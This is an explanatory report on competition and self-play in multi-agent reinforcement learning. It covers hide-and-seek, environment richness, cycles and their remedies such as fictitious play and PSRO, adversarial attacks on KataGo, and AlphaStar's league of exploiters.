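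### Agents rewarded for novelty

The novelty-trained agents were also part of an argument for competition. Researchers often encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, an approach known as intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, the program counts how often the agent has been in each state, and pays

reward = 0.1 / √N

where N is the number of visits. The first visit earns 0.1 and the hundredth earns 0.01, so the agent does best by going somewhere new.

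How much the agents moved boxes depended on how the state was defined. When Baker and colleagues included only the boxes' positions on the floor, a lone agent learned to get around and moved boxes a great deal. When they added the boxes' rotation and velocity, it moved them much less. Box movement was also low in tests with one to three agents where the state included everything hide-and-seek agents can observe.

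The number of possible states may explain this. The program sorted each number in the state into one of 30 ranges, so one box has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions, and each additional number multiplies the total by 30. With a few more numbers, almost every state is new, so an agent can earn nearly the full reward by moving around and has little reason to push a box.

Baker and colleagues also tried random network distillation, a method designed for large states. One network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The agent gets more reward in states where the predictions are bad, which are usually unfamiliar ones. This method did slightly better than counting with the full state.

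The comparison favoured the novelty agents in some ways. The researchers started all agents and objects in one quarter of the play area, which left more to explore, and trained the agents until their behaviour stopped changing. In one version, the novelty agents had the same full observations as the hide-and-seek players, who learned to build forts without being told that box positions were what mattered. This supports Baker and colleagues' claim that competition needs less guidance about what to explore.

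The comparison is much less fair as a test of which method produces better behaviour. OpenAI measured how far agents and boxes moved, but a good hider moves a few boxes a short way and then sits still. OpenAI's judgement that hide-and-seek behaviour was easier for people to interpret was based on watching the agents. This is unsurprising, because people recognise hiding as a goal but not visiting new states. The designers had also guided the hide-and-seek agents with a reward for staying out of sight, a preparation phase and boxes long enough to serve as walls.

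The two groups had different goals, and only one had opponents, so the comparison can't show how much competition contributed. Hiders trained against seekers that never improved would have been a better control, because they would have had the same goal and boxes but no new problems after solving the first few.

### Agents that already know what a ramp is

In October 2026, *AgentGarten* studied hide-and-seek with players that, unlike the original agents, had general knowledge from the start. Both players were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and each role kept its lessons in a written "playbook". Within ten rounds, they were building cover and using ramps to cross walls.

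By Beck's definition, these agents used tools just as the 2019 agents did, because the definition concerns what a tool user does, regardless of how it learned to do it. The behaviour is probably also emergent in the narrow sense, but this is much less interesting because GPT-6 Astra had already learned from human writing what ramps are for. That writing very probably included accounts of OpenAI's experiment, which news outlets covered widely.

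Competition may not have contributed much to the agents' progress. *AgentGarten* used the same cycle of practice and review in four other simulated worlds without opponents. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge cut their time from 71 to 41 seconds in four rounds. A wheel loader in a quarry improved its score from 30 to 90.9 out of 100, although it scored nothing in the second round. Each round had only one attempt, so some of these changes could be luck, but they suggest that such agents can improve quickly without an opponent.

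*AgentGarten* offers slightly better evidence of understanding than the 2019 experiment. The seeker that moved its ramp closer after a jump fell short had found the right thing to change. But this is a single recorded case and could have been a lucky guess, and the chimpanzees in Povinelli's experiments also found solutions by repeated attempts. A stronger test would check whether lessons from one world help in another. *AgentGarten* gave each world its own playbook and leaves that test for future work.

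## How far the environment limits what competition can produce

Baker and colleagues described the range of strategies in hide-and-seek as "inherently bounded" and expected no more than the six stages they had seen. They also trained agents in simpler versions of the game, some of which produced only two stages. Comparing the versions gives some idea of which parts of an environment lead to further stages.

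### Taking away the walls

In the full game, nearly everything changes from one episode to the next. Baker and colleagues removed this variation step by step, keeping the batch size the same.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
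| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2, with moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2, with moving shields |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

With random walls, one hider and one seeker went through all six stages even when the number and shapes of the boxes never changed. Without walls, no version got past four stages. In two of the one-against-one versions, the hider ran away holding a box between itself and the seeker. The table's last row has no note of this behavior, so its second stage was presumably an ordinary fort.

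Baker and colleagues think varied layouts help agents explore. Among millions of random layouts, some will have a corner that a single box can close off. A hider that pushes a box there by accident gets a reward, and can later learn to build where the walls help less. The walls themselves may also matter, because a hider that uses one as a side of its fort has fewer boxes to move before the seekers start.

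The table can't show which explanation is right, because removing the walls also removed their variation, and no row has walls that stay in one place. But the later strategies were probably possible without walls. Hiders can build a fort entirely from boxes, and nothing in the rules stops a seeker from surfing to it across an open floor. The varied teams that stopped at four stages may just have needed more training. The table doesn't give the number of runs or episodes behind each row.

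The effect of team size may have a simpler cause. A hider can block a single seeker's view with one box, but three seekers can look from several sides, which gives the hiders a reason to build a closed shelter. If so, larger teams mattered because they made the hiders' problem harder, and always using three agents per side might have worked as well as varying the team sizes.

### A room that stays in place

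Baker and colleagues' quadrant environment, the one-room version that produced the first four stages, comes closest to the missing test because its interior walls never move. Agents could therefore learn to use walls without a new floor plan in every game, although the doorways and starting positions still varied. The task was also easier, because both boxes started inside the room and the hiders only had to push them into the doorways.

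The limit is much clearer in this version. Once the hiders have sealed the only ramp inside with them, the seekers have nothing to climb, so no amount of training would get them in unless the simulator has a flaw.

### Food as a reason to build

Baker and colleagues also gave hiders food in two versions of the game. In the first, five pellets lay close together near the centre, and each could earn the hiders 1 point per time step. Hiders could eat only after the preparation phase, while all of them were out of the seekers' sight and the food was close and visible. They learned to build their forts around the food.

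The amount the hiders ate fell as the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, levelled off once the seekers used ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned ramp defence. The extra reward changed where the hiders built, but the game still had only four stages.

In the second version, a pellet disappeared when a hider reached it, and a new one appeared elsewhere in a central square. Three hiders had eight long boxes in an otherwise empty area. To be sure of reaching every pellet, they had to build a fort around the whole square.

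| Side of the food square | Perimeter of the square | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 of the area's width | 0.67 widths | Large fort after 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 0.80 widths | Large fort after 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 1.00 width | Small fort, food ignored |

Making the perimeter 20% longer tripled the training needed. When it was made another 25% longer, the hiders gave up on the food and built a small fort for themselves. They could have enclosed the largest square only if each box covered at least an eighth of the area's width. If the boxes were that long, the hiders had probably settled for a small fort because it already kept them out of sight, which an unfinished large one wouldn't do. Someone watching the training would see the hiders stop improving whether the large fort was impossible or they had settled for a small one.

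### What "rich" means

Researchers often say that competition needs a rich environment, but "rich" can mean that the environment has many objects, many layouts, many ways to combine its objects, or changes that outlast the agents who made them. An environment can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a warehouse with 10,000 identical crates has many objects but may offer little to do with them.

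In hide-and-seek, the number of objects seems to have mattered less than how they could interact. Box surfing gave the boxes a second use as vehicles, which led to two more stages without any new object. More boxes of the same kind would mostly have given the hiders more to lock. A new kind of object that can interact with all n existing kinds adds n new kinds of pairing, while another copy of an existing object adds none.

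### More rivals and more space

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) studied competition in a world modelled on online role-playing games. Agents get 1 point for every time step they survive. They use one unit each of food and water per step, and can attack one another to steal more. Water never runs out, but a forest tile gives 5 units of food and then takes 40 steps on average to grow back. At that rate, one agent would need about eight forest tiles to live indefinitely, and 128 agents would need about 1,000.

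Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds capped at 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put agents from different worlds together. Those from the more crowded worlds always survived longer. Crowded worlds also had more species, each with its own network, so the variety of rivals may have contributed to the result as well as their number.

On a single fixed map, agents explored more when there were more of them, and different species settled in different regions. On random maps, populations of every size explored well, so varied maps could replace rivals as a reason to explore. They did not replace every benefit of having more rivals, because agents from the larger populations still won the tournaments.

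Suarez and colleagues nevertheless call competition "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". They compare environments to climates, noting that jungles support more species than deserts. Later designers enriched the world by hand, and *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a version with equipment, trade, computer-controlled characters and eight skills to train. Leibo and colleagues had hoped competition would make this slow design work unnecessary.

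The size of the world can matter too. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, let populations of more than 60,000 agents evolve on grids of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells. The agents had no reward, but those that gathered enough resources could produce offspring with slightly altered copies of their networks. Some behaviours appeared only in large enough worlds, and long trips inland for resources developed more reliably there. The starting population grew in proportion to the area, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of space from that of population size. Agents without a compass were much worse at these trips, so their senses also limited what they could learn.

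### Learning to drive in varied traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained a driving policy over 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. One network controlled up to 150 road users at once, including cars, trucks and cyclists.

The eight maps had only 136 kilometres of road between them, but the program randomly stretched, skewed and flipped them. It also varied each vehicle's size, destination and reward weights, such as those for avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. As a result, some drivers were cautious and a few drove against traffic. Drivers couldn't see one another's goals or reward weights, so they had to cope with all kinds of drivers.

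Skills appeared gradually. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of a highway to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted across all vehicles, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion steps they avoided collisions, but only the cars on the right got through. Merging began to work at around 5 billion steps, and by 100 billion every car got through reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merged, took a trillion steps.

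The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three simulated driving benchmarks without training on any of them. Its scores eventually levelled off, but the benchmarks left little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence about the limits of self-play. On one benchmark, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five.

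Gigaflow is less useful as evidence about competition because, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out, driving is probably not a zero-sum game. Two drivers who meet at a junction both lose if they crash, and both can reach their destinations if one gives way.

Other studies suggest that Gigaflow's results owe much to its varied training conditions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers by self-play for 100 billion steps without varying their rewards. They drove differently among copies of themselves than among cars that followed a standard set of rules, and more training did not close this gap. According to the paper, Gigaflow's random reward weights solved this problem. In *DriveZero* (2026), self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car in the same simulator, even with twice as many updates.

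The policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) were trained only on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They did worse than Gigaflow's policies and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. The single map may not be the main reason, since the study also lists scale and reward design among the remaining challenges.

### Worlds that keep what agents make

Hide-and-seek agents never improve a fort from an earlier episode, because every episode starts afresh. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents can build on what others have left behind. The agents run on a language model, must find food to survive, and live for at most 100 time steps. They can write notes that outlast them and edit notes that others have left. Some notes recorded where food was, and others set out rules for sharing it.

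In one set of runs, agents could write notes but not see them afterwards. The populations survived longer than in the standard runs, but few of their notes built on earlier ones, which is unsurprising because an agent can hardly build on a note it can't see. The more informative result is that these agents also divided work less and were more aggressive.

In the standard runs, the longest chain of notes, each drawing on the one before, averaged 175 notes, compared with 102 when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* interprets this as evidence that plentiful food led to novelty without much accumulation. But populations with plentiful food lasted only 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard runs, so their chains grew faster.

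Long chains didn't steadily produce new ideas either. The language model that rated the notes gave most of them zero for novelty. In one series, agents issued commands, others replied with manifestos for freedom, and then the commands came back. The lasting record let agents continue an old argument, but it didn't stop them from repeating it.

Letting agents change their environment may also fail to produce more complex behaviour if they can't make use of the changes. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026), simple agents could release a chemical into their surroundings, while a control group used the same energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, behaviour had become no more complex in either group. In small preliminary tests, complexity began to increase once the agents' networks could also grow, much as it had for Stanley and Miikkulainen's duelling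 robots in 2004.

### Opponents as part of the environment

The environment arguably limits what competition can produce, because an opponent can't make anything happen that the rules don't allow. Better seekers, for example, would not make the single ramp in the quadrant environment reappear outside the room. If this is right, agents eventually run out of useful things to discover, and only a designer, or a program that designs levels, can give them more.

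The reply is that an agent's environment includes its opponents. In symbols, the chance that an agent's action a leads from situation s to situation s′ is

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

Here T stands for the fixed rules of the game, and π(b | s) is the chance that the opponent takes action b in state s. The sum is over all the opponent's possible actions. When the opponent learns, π changes and so does P, even though T stays the same. In this sense, an agent that shares a forest with 127 hungry rivals is in a different environment from an agent alone in the same forest.

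The reply has a limit, because if T gives an outcome a probability of zero for every possible b, the formula makes P zero too, whatever the opponent has learned. The environment therefore sets a ceiling, but the agents must have reached it for it to explain why learning stopped. They had reached it in the quadrant environment, but probably not in the open arena without walls.

Agents won't necessarily keep developing more complex behaviour just because their environment allows it. In Core War, a game whose simulated computer can in principle run any program, Kumar and colleagues found that competing programs converged on similar behaviour.

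## Why self-play cycles or converges

Agents in self-play may keep returning to strategies they have already used, even when the game has plenty left to discover. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, this can happen while the win rate looks good.

### Winning every time and getting nowhere

As in the penalty kick, a small bias in one player can push the other to an extreme. If one player slightly favours rock and plays paper and scissors equally often, the other's best response is to play paper every time.

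The best response to constant paper is constant scissors, and the best response to that is constant rock. If version 1 of an agent plays rock and each new version trains only against the latest one, the results are as follows:

| Version | Plays | Against the previous version | Against two versions back | Against three versions back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paper | Wins | – | – |
| 3 | Scissors | Wins | Loses | – |
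| 4 | Rock | Wins | Loses | Draws |
| 5 | Paper | Wins | Loses | Draws |

Each version wins every game against its predecessor, so a researcher who checks only those games will always see a 100% win rate. But version 301 plays rock, just as version 1 did, and against the 300 earlier versions it wins 100 games, loses 100 and draws 100.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version will also beat all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where each agent has a skill rating and the difference between two ratings determines the result, but not in rock-paper-scissors.

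### Splitting results into skill and cycles

Most games combine differences in skill with cycles like those in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the results of any symmetric zero-sum game, where both players have the same options, split into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Suppose agent A beats B in 85% of games, B beats C in 85%, and C beats A in 55%. Subtracting 50 from each win percentage gives an antisymmetric table, in which A's score against B is the opposite of B's score against A:

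| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +35 | −5 | +10 |
| B | −35 | 0 | +35 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −35 | 0 | −10 |

An agent's rating is its average score, counting 0 for games against itself. The transitive part of a result is the difference between the two ratings, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

- A against B: 35 = (10 − 0) + 25
- B against C: 35 = (0 − (−10)) + 25
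- C against A: 5 = (−10 − 10) + 25

The remainder is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 25 points, so every agent's gains and losses cancel out. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which applies the same method to language-model alignment, proves that only one such split exists.

In this example, self-play that starts with C moves to B and then to A, and the rating rises each time. It then returns to C, because C's cyclic advantage of 25 points over A is larger than A's rating lead of 20. If the cyclic advantage were only 5 points, A would beat C in 65% of games, and self-play would stop at A.

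These ratings depend on which agents are in the table. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's average to 6.25 and raises B's to 8.75, so B looks strongest even though no agent plays differently. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare whole populations by their Nash equilibria. Here, the equilibrium uses A and C about 47% of the time each and B about 7%, and adding a copy of C would only split C's 47% between the two copies.

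### The spinning top

Self-play has worked very well in Go and chess, which suggests that cycles don't dominate every game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies beat one another in cycles at that level. The bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everybody. The middle is wide because average players can have many styles, each good against some opponents and bad against others. Near the top, results depend mostly on skill, so the cycles shrink.

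Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long games contain enormous cycles. Two Go players could use their opening moves to exchange code numbers, each placing stones on their own half of the board. They could then look up the winner for that pair of numbers in a list, and the other player could resign. Since the list can name either player as the winner of each pairing, it can form a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody would play Go like this, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't establish the spinning-top shape.

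To look for evidence of this shape, they studied eight small board games, including Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they used about 1,000 programs that looked different numbers of moves ahead, including some that tried to lose. They found the Nash equilibrium of all the programs, removed the programs it used to form the top layer, and repeated this with the rest. The layers were largest at middling skill. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces among several battlefields, the layers kept growing as skill increased, so not every game has this shape.

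The evidence is suggestive, but the boards were tiny. The narrow top may also be partly due to the choice of programs, since programs that can search a small game to the end tend to play alike. Czarnecki and colleagues found a similar shape in the results of 900 StarCraft II agents, but they warn that it partly reflects how those agents were trained. The earliest agents looked as if they were trying to lose because all the later ones had trained to beat them.

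The researchers also simulated learning with populations of different sizes. They started with the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest program that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size nearly always reached the best strategy. The critical size was a single program in a purely transitive game, and no population was large enough in a purely cyclic one.

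### What the remedies guarantee

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a learner trains against the average of all past opponents instead of the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and switches moves whenever two are equally good will next play paper twice, scissors three times and rock three times. After 24 rounds, it has played rock 7 times, paper 8 times and scissors 9 times. Its choices still cycle, but the share of each move approaches one third.

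In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies, these averages always approach a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee doesn't apply to the latest agent, which may play only scissors. The guarantee also assumes exact best responses, whereas training a neural network usually produces only approximate ones.

Training against a sample of past versions, as the sumo wrestlers did, is a rough form of fictitious play. Czarnecki and colleagues consider games whose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy beats all those in the layers below. They prove that training a fixed-size population can't stay in a cycle if each new agent has to beat every current member and the population is at least as large as the widest layer. This helps explain why large populations work, but it doesn't show how large they need to be for a game like Go, because nobody can measure the widest layer.

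Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. The "oracle" is whatever training method finds a good response to that mixture. Each round has four steps:

1. Play every pair of agents against each other to fill in the table of results.
2. Calculate the Nash equilibrium of the table.
3. Train a new agent against the equilibrium mixture.
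4. Add it to the population.

With agents A, B and C above, the new agent would play about 47% of its games against A, another 47% against C, and the rest against B. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that an agent that beats the equilibrium mixture can't be equivalent to any combination of the existing agents. In a finite game with exact best responses, the process must eventually reach an equilibrium of the whole game, because there are finitely many strategies to add. However, the table grows quickly, with 4,950 pairings for 100 agents.

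Balduzzi and colleagues tested several methods on Colonel Blotto and a related game. A variant of PSRO that trains agents against opponents they already beat did best, and self-play did worst. But that comparison used only self-play's final agent. When the researchers kept all the agents self-play produced, it slightly outperformed standard PSRO in Blotto. Keeping old agents may therefore have mattered more in Blotto than choosing opponents carefully.

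### Digital Red Queen

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of a longer memory in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing instructions. Each tries to make the others crash, for example by writing an instruction that stops any program that reaches it. Warriors can also copy or rewrite themselves.

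Digital Red Queen uses a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify warriors. In each round, it evolves a new champion against earlier champions. To keep the search varied, it sorts candidates by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and saves the best of each kind. Without this sorting, the warriors performed worse, especially in later rounds.

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these opponents, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one evolved warrior. But the average evolved warrior beat or drew with only 27.9% of them, so most had learned to exploit one opponent.

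The researchers then ran several rounds from each of 96 human-written starting warriors, varying how many past champions each new warrior had to face. They counted cycles of three, in which one warrior beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first. Requiring new warriors to face ten past champions instead of one cut the number of cycles by 77%.

The warriors also got better against human-written opponents they had never met, and one beat 80% of them. They improved even when each champion faced only its immediate predecessor. A population can therefore make progress while it has many cycles, much as a game can have both a transitive and a cyclic part.

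The 96 runs also drifted towards similar behaviour, measured by how well each warrior did against each human-written opponent, but the warriors' code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different species evolving eyes independently. The drift was weak and visible only across many runs, and at the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. All the runs used the same language model and scoring rule, which may have pushed them in the same direction.

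### Why escaping cycles is not endless novelty

A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each option a third of the time no longer cycles, but also has nothing left to learn. The standard remedies for cycling aim for strategies that are hard to beat, and a game may have only a few of those. If the spinning-top picture is right, the variety of strategies also tends to shrink as players become more skilled.

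Training can also reach an equilibrium long before agents have explored the whole game. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine adding a move to a complicated game that always forces a draw. Making that move every time is an equilibrium, because no opponent can beat it. Standard PSRO could stop there, even though the rest of the game would be as complex as before.

In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish finding the most robust strategy from finding all the ways to beat an opponent. They pursue the second goal by evolving both sides of a game in turn and selecting opponents that pose different challenges. But Balduzzi and colleagues warn that rewarding variety, as their variant of PSRO does, could fill a population with narrow specialists, each with a trick that works against only one opponent.

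### A collapse that the win rate did not show

In self-play, a steady 50% win rate can hide a serious decline. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents to play a game on a 10×10 grid. An agent paints each tile it enters and can lock a tile so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles after 250 steps wins.

Between 8,000 and 12,000 games, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. The agents were adapting to each other equally fast, so their win rates against each other stayed near 50% throughout. Singh calls this pattern competitive overfitting.

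A high win rate can be just as misleading. In a run without rescaled inputs, an agent won 97–100% of its recent games against its training partner but only 12.6% against the random player.

Singh describes the collapse as a Nash equilibrium between two specialised agents. This can't be right if only winning counts, because an equilibrium strategy in a fair zero-sum game doesn't lose more often than it wins against any opponent. The rewards may have contributed to the collapse. An agent got 0.5 points for each tile it locked and only 1 point for winning, so it could collect a good reward and still lose.

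To remedy the collapse, Singh replaced the learning opponent with the random player in 20% of games. Across ten training runs, agents won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player, with a range of 55.7% to 93.9%. This shows that the agents can keep a skill they continue to practise, but it is weak evidence of general skill because the test opponent was also a training opponent. The original collapse also appears to come from a single run.

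### Blind spots in Go programs

The sumo wrestlers that lost to a kneeling opponent weren't especially good at sumo, so stronger agents might have fewer weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this by training attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

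The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, then passed as well to end the game. The attacker won because its scattered stones prevented KataGo from scoring territory that KataGo seemed to control. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained another attacker, using 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took. The new attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning was often above 99% until just before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

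This attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but professionals would easily beat the attacker, since even amateurs can. The results therefore form a cycle. If the spinning top had clean layers, such a weak player could never beat a very strong one. So either the layers in Go are only approximate or KataGo is further from the top than its results against people suggest.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others have since beaten several Go programs in the same way.

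### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the improved program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each one:

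| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
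| Different network design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking stones back.

The defences helped. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. However, it had used less than 5% as much computing as the program it attacked.

The nine rounds of attack and defence were an arms race rather than a cycle, since each side could generally beat its opponents from earlier rounds. But all the attackers used some version of the ring, with differences that would hardly matter to a human defender. The defender learned to handle each version without learning the general lesson, which people can easily teach a novice.

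The network in the last row was a vision transformer. Go programs usually use convolutional networks, which might find large rings hard to recognise, so Tseng and colleagues tried a different design. The transformer had the same weakness, so they suspect self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these rings on purpose. They could not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks, and they did not test whether training against a varied population, as in PSRO, would remove the weakness.

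## Leagues of opponents in AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

KataGo's developers added the ring attack to its training only after other people had found it. Developers can also train opponents solely to find such weaknesses while the main agent is still learning. DeepMind did this for AlphaStar, which reached the top league of human players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. That same year, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after training only against current and past copies of itself.

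### Starting from human games

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings and raises an army, mostly out of the opponent's sight. Players use one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. An army that beats one opponent may be useless against another, so strategies often form cycles in which each beats the next.

New strategies are also hard to find. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training discourages it from building them before it can learn how good they are. An agent exploring at random would have to find a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

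Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by imitating human players. They trained a network for each race to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players, then refined it on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Later training penalized the agents when their action probabilities differed from the imitation network's, and in some games it also rewarded the main agents for following a build order (the first 20 buildings and units) taken from a human game.

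### Three kinds of league member

A league is a managed pool of current and past agents that supplies training opponents. In AlphaStar's league, 12 agents trained at the same time for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system periodically added frozen copies of these agents to the league as permanent members, and there were almost 900 copies by the end.

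| | Trains against | A copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past members (50%), and past main exploiters and older main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or a mixture of current and older ones if it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time a copy joins |
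| League exploiter | All past members | When it beats every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With a 25% chance each time a copy joins |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no member of the league can beat. An exploiter's strategy may be easy to counter, but the main agents still have to learn the counter. Resetting the exploiters encourages them to find different weaknesses instead of improving one attack indefinitely.

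### Choosing the hardest opponents

Choosing past opponents at random, as in fictitious play, wastes many games on members that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead used prioritised fictitious self-play, which favours the opponents that give the agent the most trouble. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the chance of choosing opponent i is

P(i) = (1 − xᵢ)ᵖ / Σⱼ (1 − xⱼ)ᵖ

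The sum covers all the candidates, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest ones. With three opponents and p set to 2, the weights add up to 0.90, which gives these shares:

| Agent's win rate | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Share with weight x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 32% |

The rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose an agent beats 899 members of the league 90% of the time but beats one exploiter only 20% of the time. If opponents were chosen with equal probability, the agent would meet the exploiter about once in 900 games and could almost ignore it. With the squared weights, it meets the exploiter about once in 15 games.

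An agent also learns little from opponents that beat it every time. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the system therefore used the weight x(1 − x), which favours even matches.

### What the exploiters and the human data added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the system in shorter runs with one race on one map. Each run had roughly a twentieth of the experience a main agent got in full training. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

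| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Competition without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then competition | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Reward for following human build orders | 1,540 |
| Main exploiters | 1,693 |
| League exploiters | 1,824 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" bot scores 418. Agents trained without human data did much worse than the very easy bot. A longer run might have done better, so the result doesn't prove that self-play can't learn StarCraft from scratch. But human games clearly helped beyond providing a starting point, since competition added only 84 points to imitation until the researchers also kept the agents close to human play.

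The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points. This figure may slightly overstate their value, because the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, and agents that had trained with exploiters were probably better prepared for those opponents.

Playing the latest version mattered about as much. Agents trained only against past versions were rated 1,273, even with the prioritised choice of opponents, while agents trained only against the latest version were rated 1,519. Mixing the two raised the rating only slightly, to 1,540, but greatly reduced forgetting. Agents trained on the mix won an average of 71% of games against the past version they did worst against, compared with 46% for agents trained only against the latest version.

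In another test, removing the limit on how many actions an agent could take per minute lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have learned more about controlling individual units than about varied strategies. If so, competition pushed them towards the easiest way to improve.

### AlphaStar against people

AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online system, which assigned its opponents and maps. It saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and could take at most 22 separate actions in five seconds. The agents trained by imitation ranked in the top 16% of players. After 27 days of league training, the agents were in the top 0.5%.

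The final agents won 61 of 90 games and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. The agents for all three races reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Protoss did best, winning 25 of 30 games, while the other two races won 18 of 30 each.

The league's internal results suggest that the agents were not cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium of all the members created so far. The equilibrium gave most of its weight to recent members, whereas with cycling, old members would have repeatedly regained weight. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 test opponents that had learned particular human strategies outside the league.

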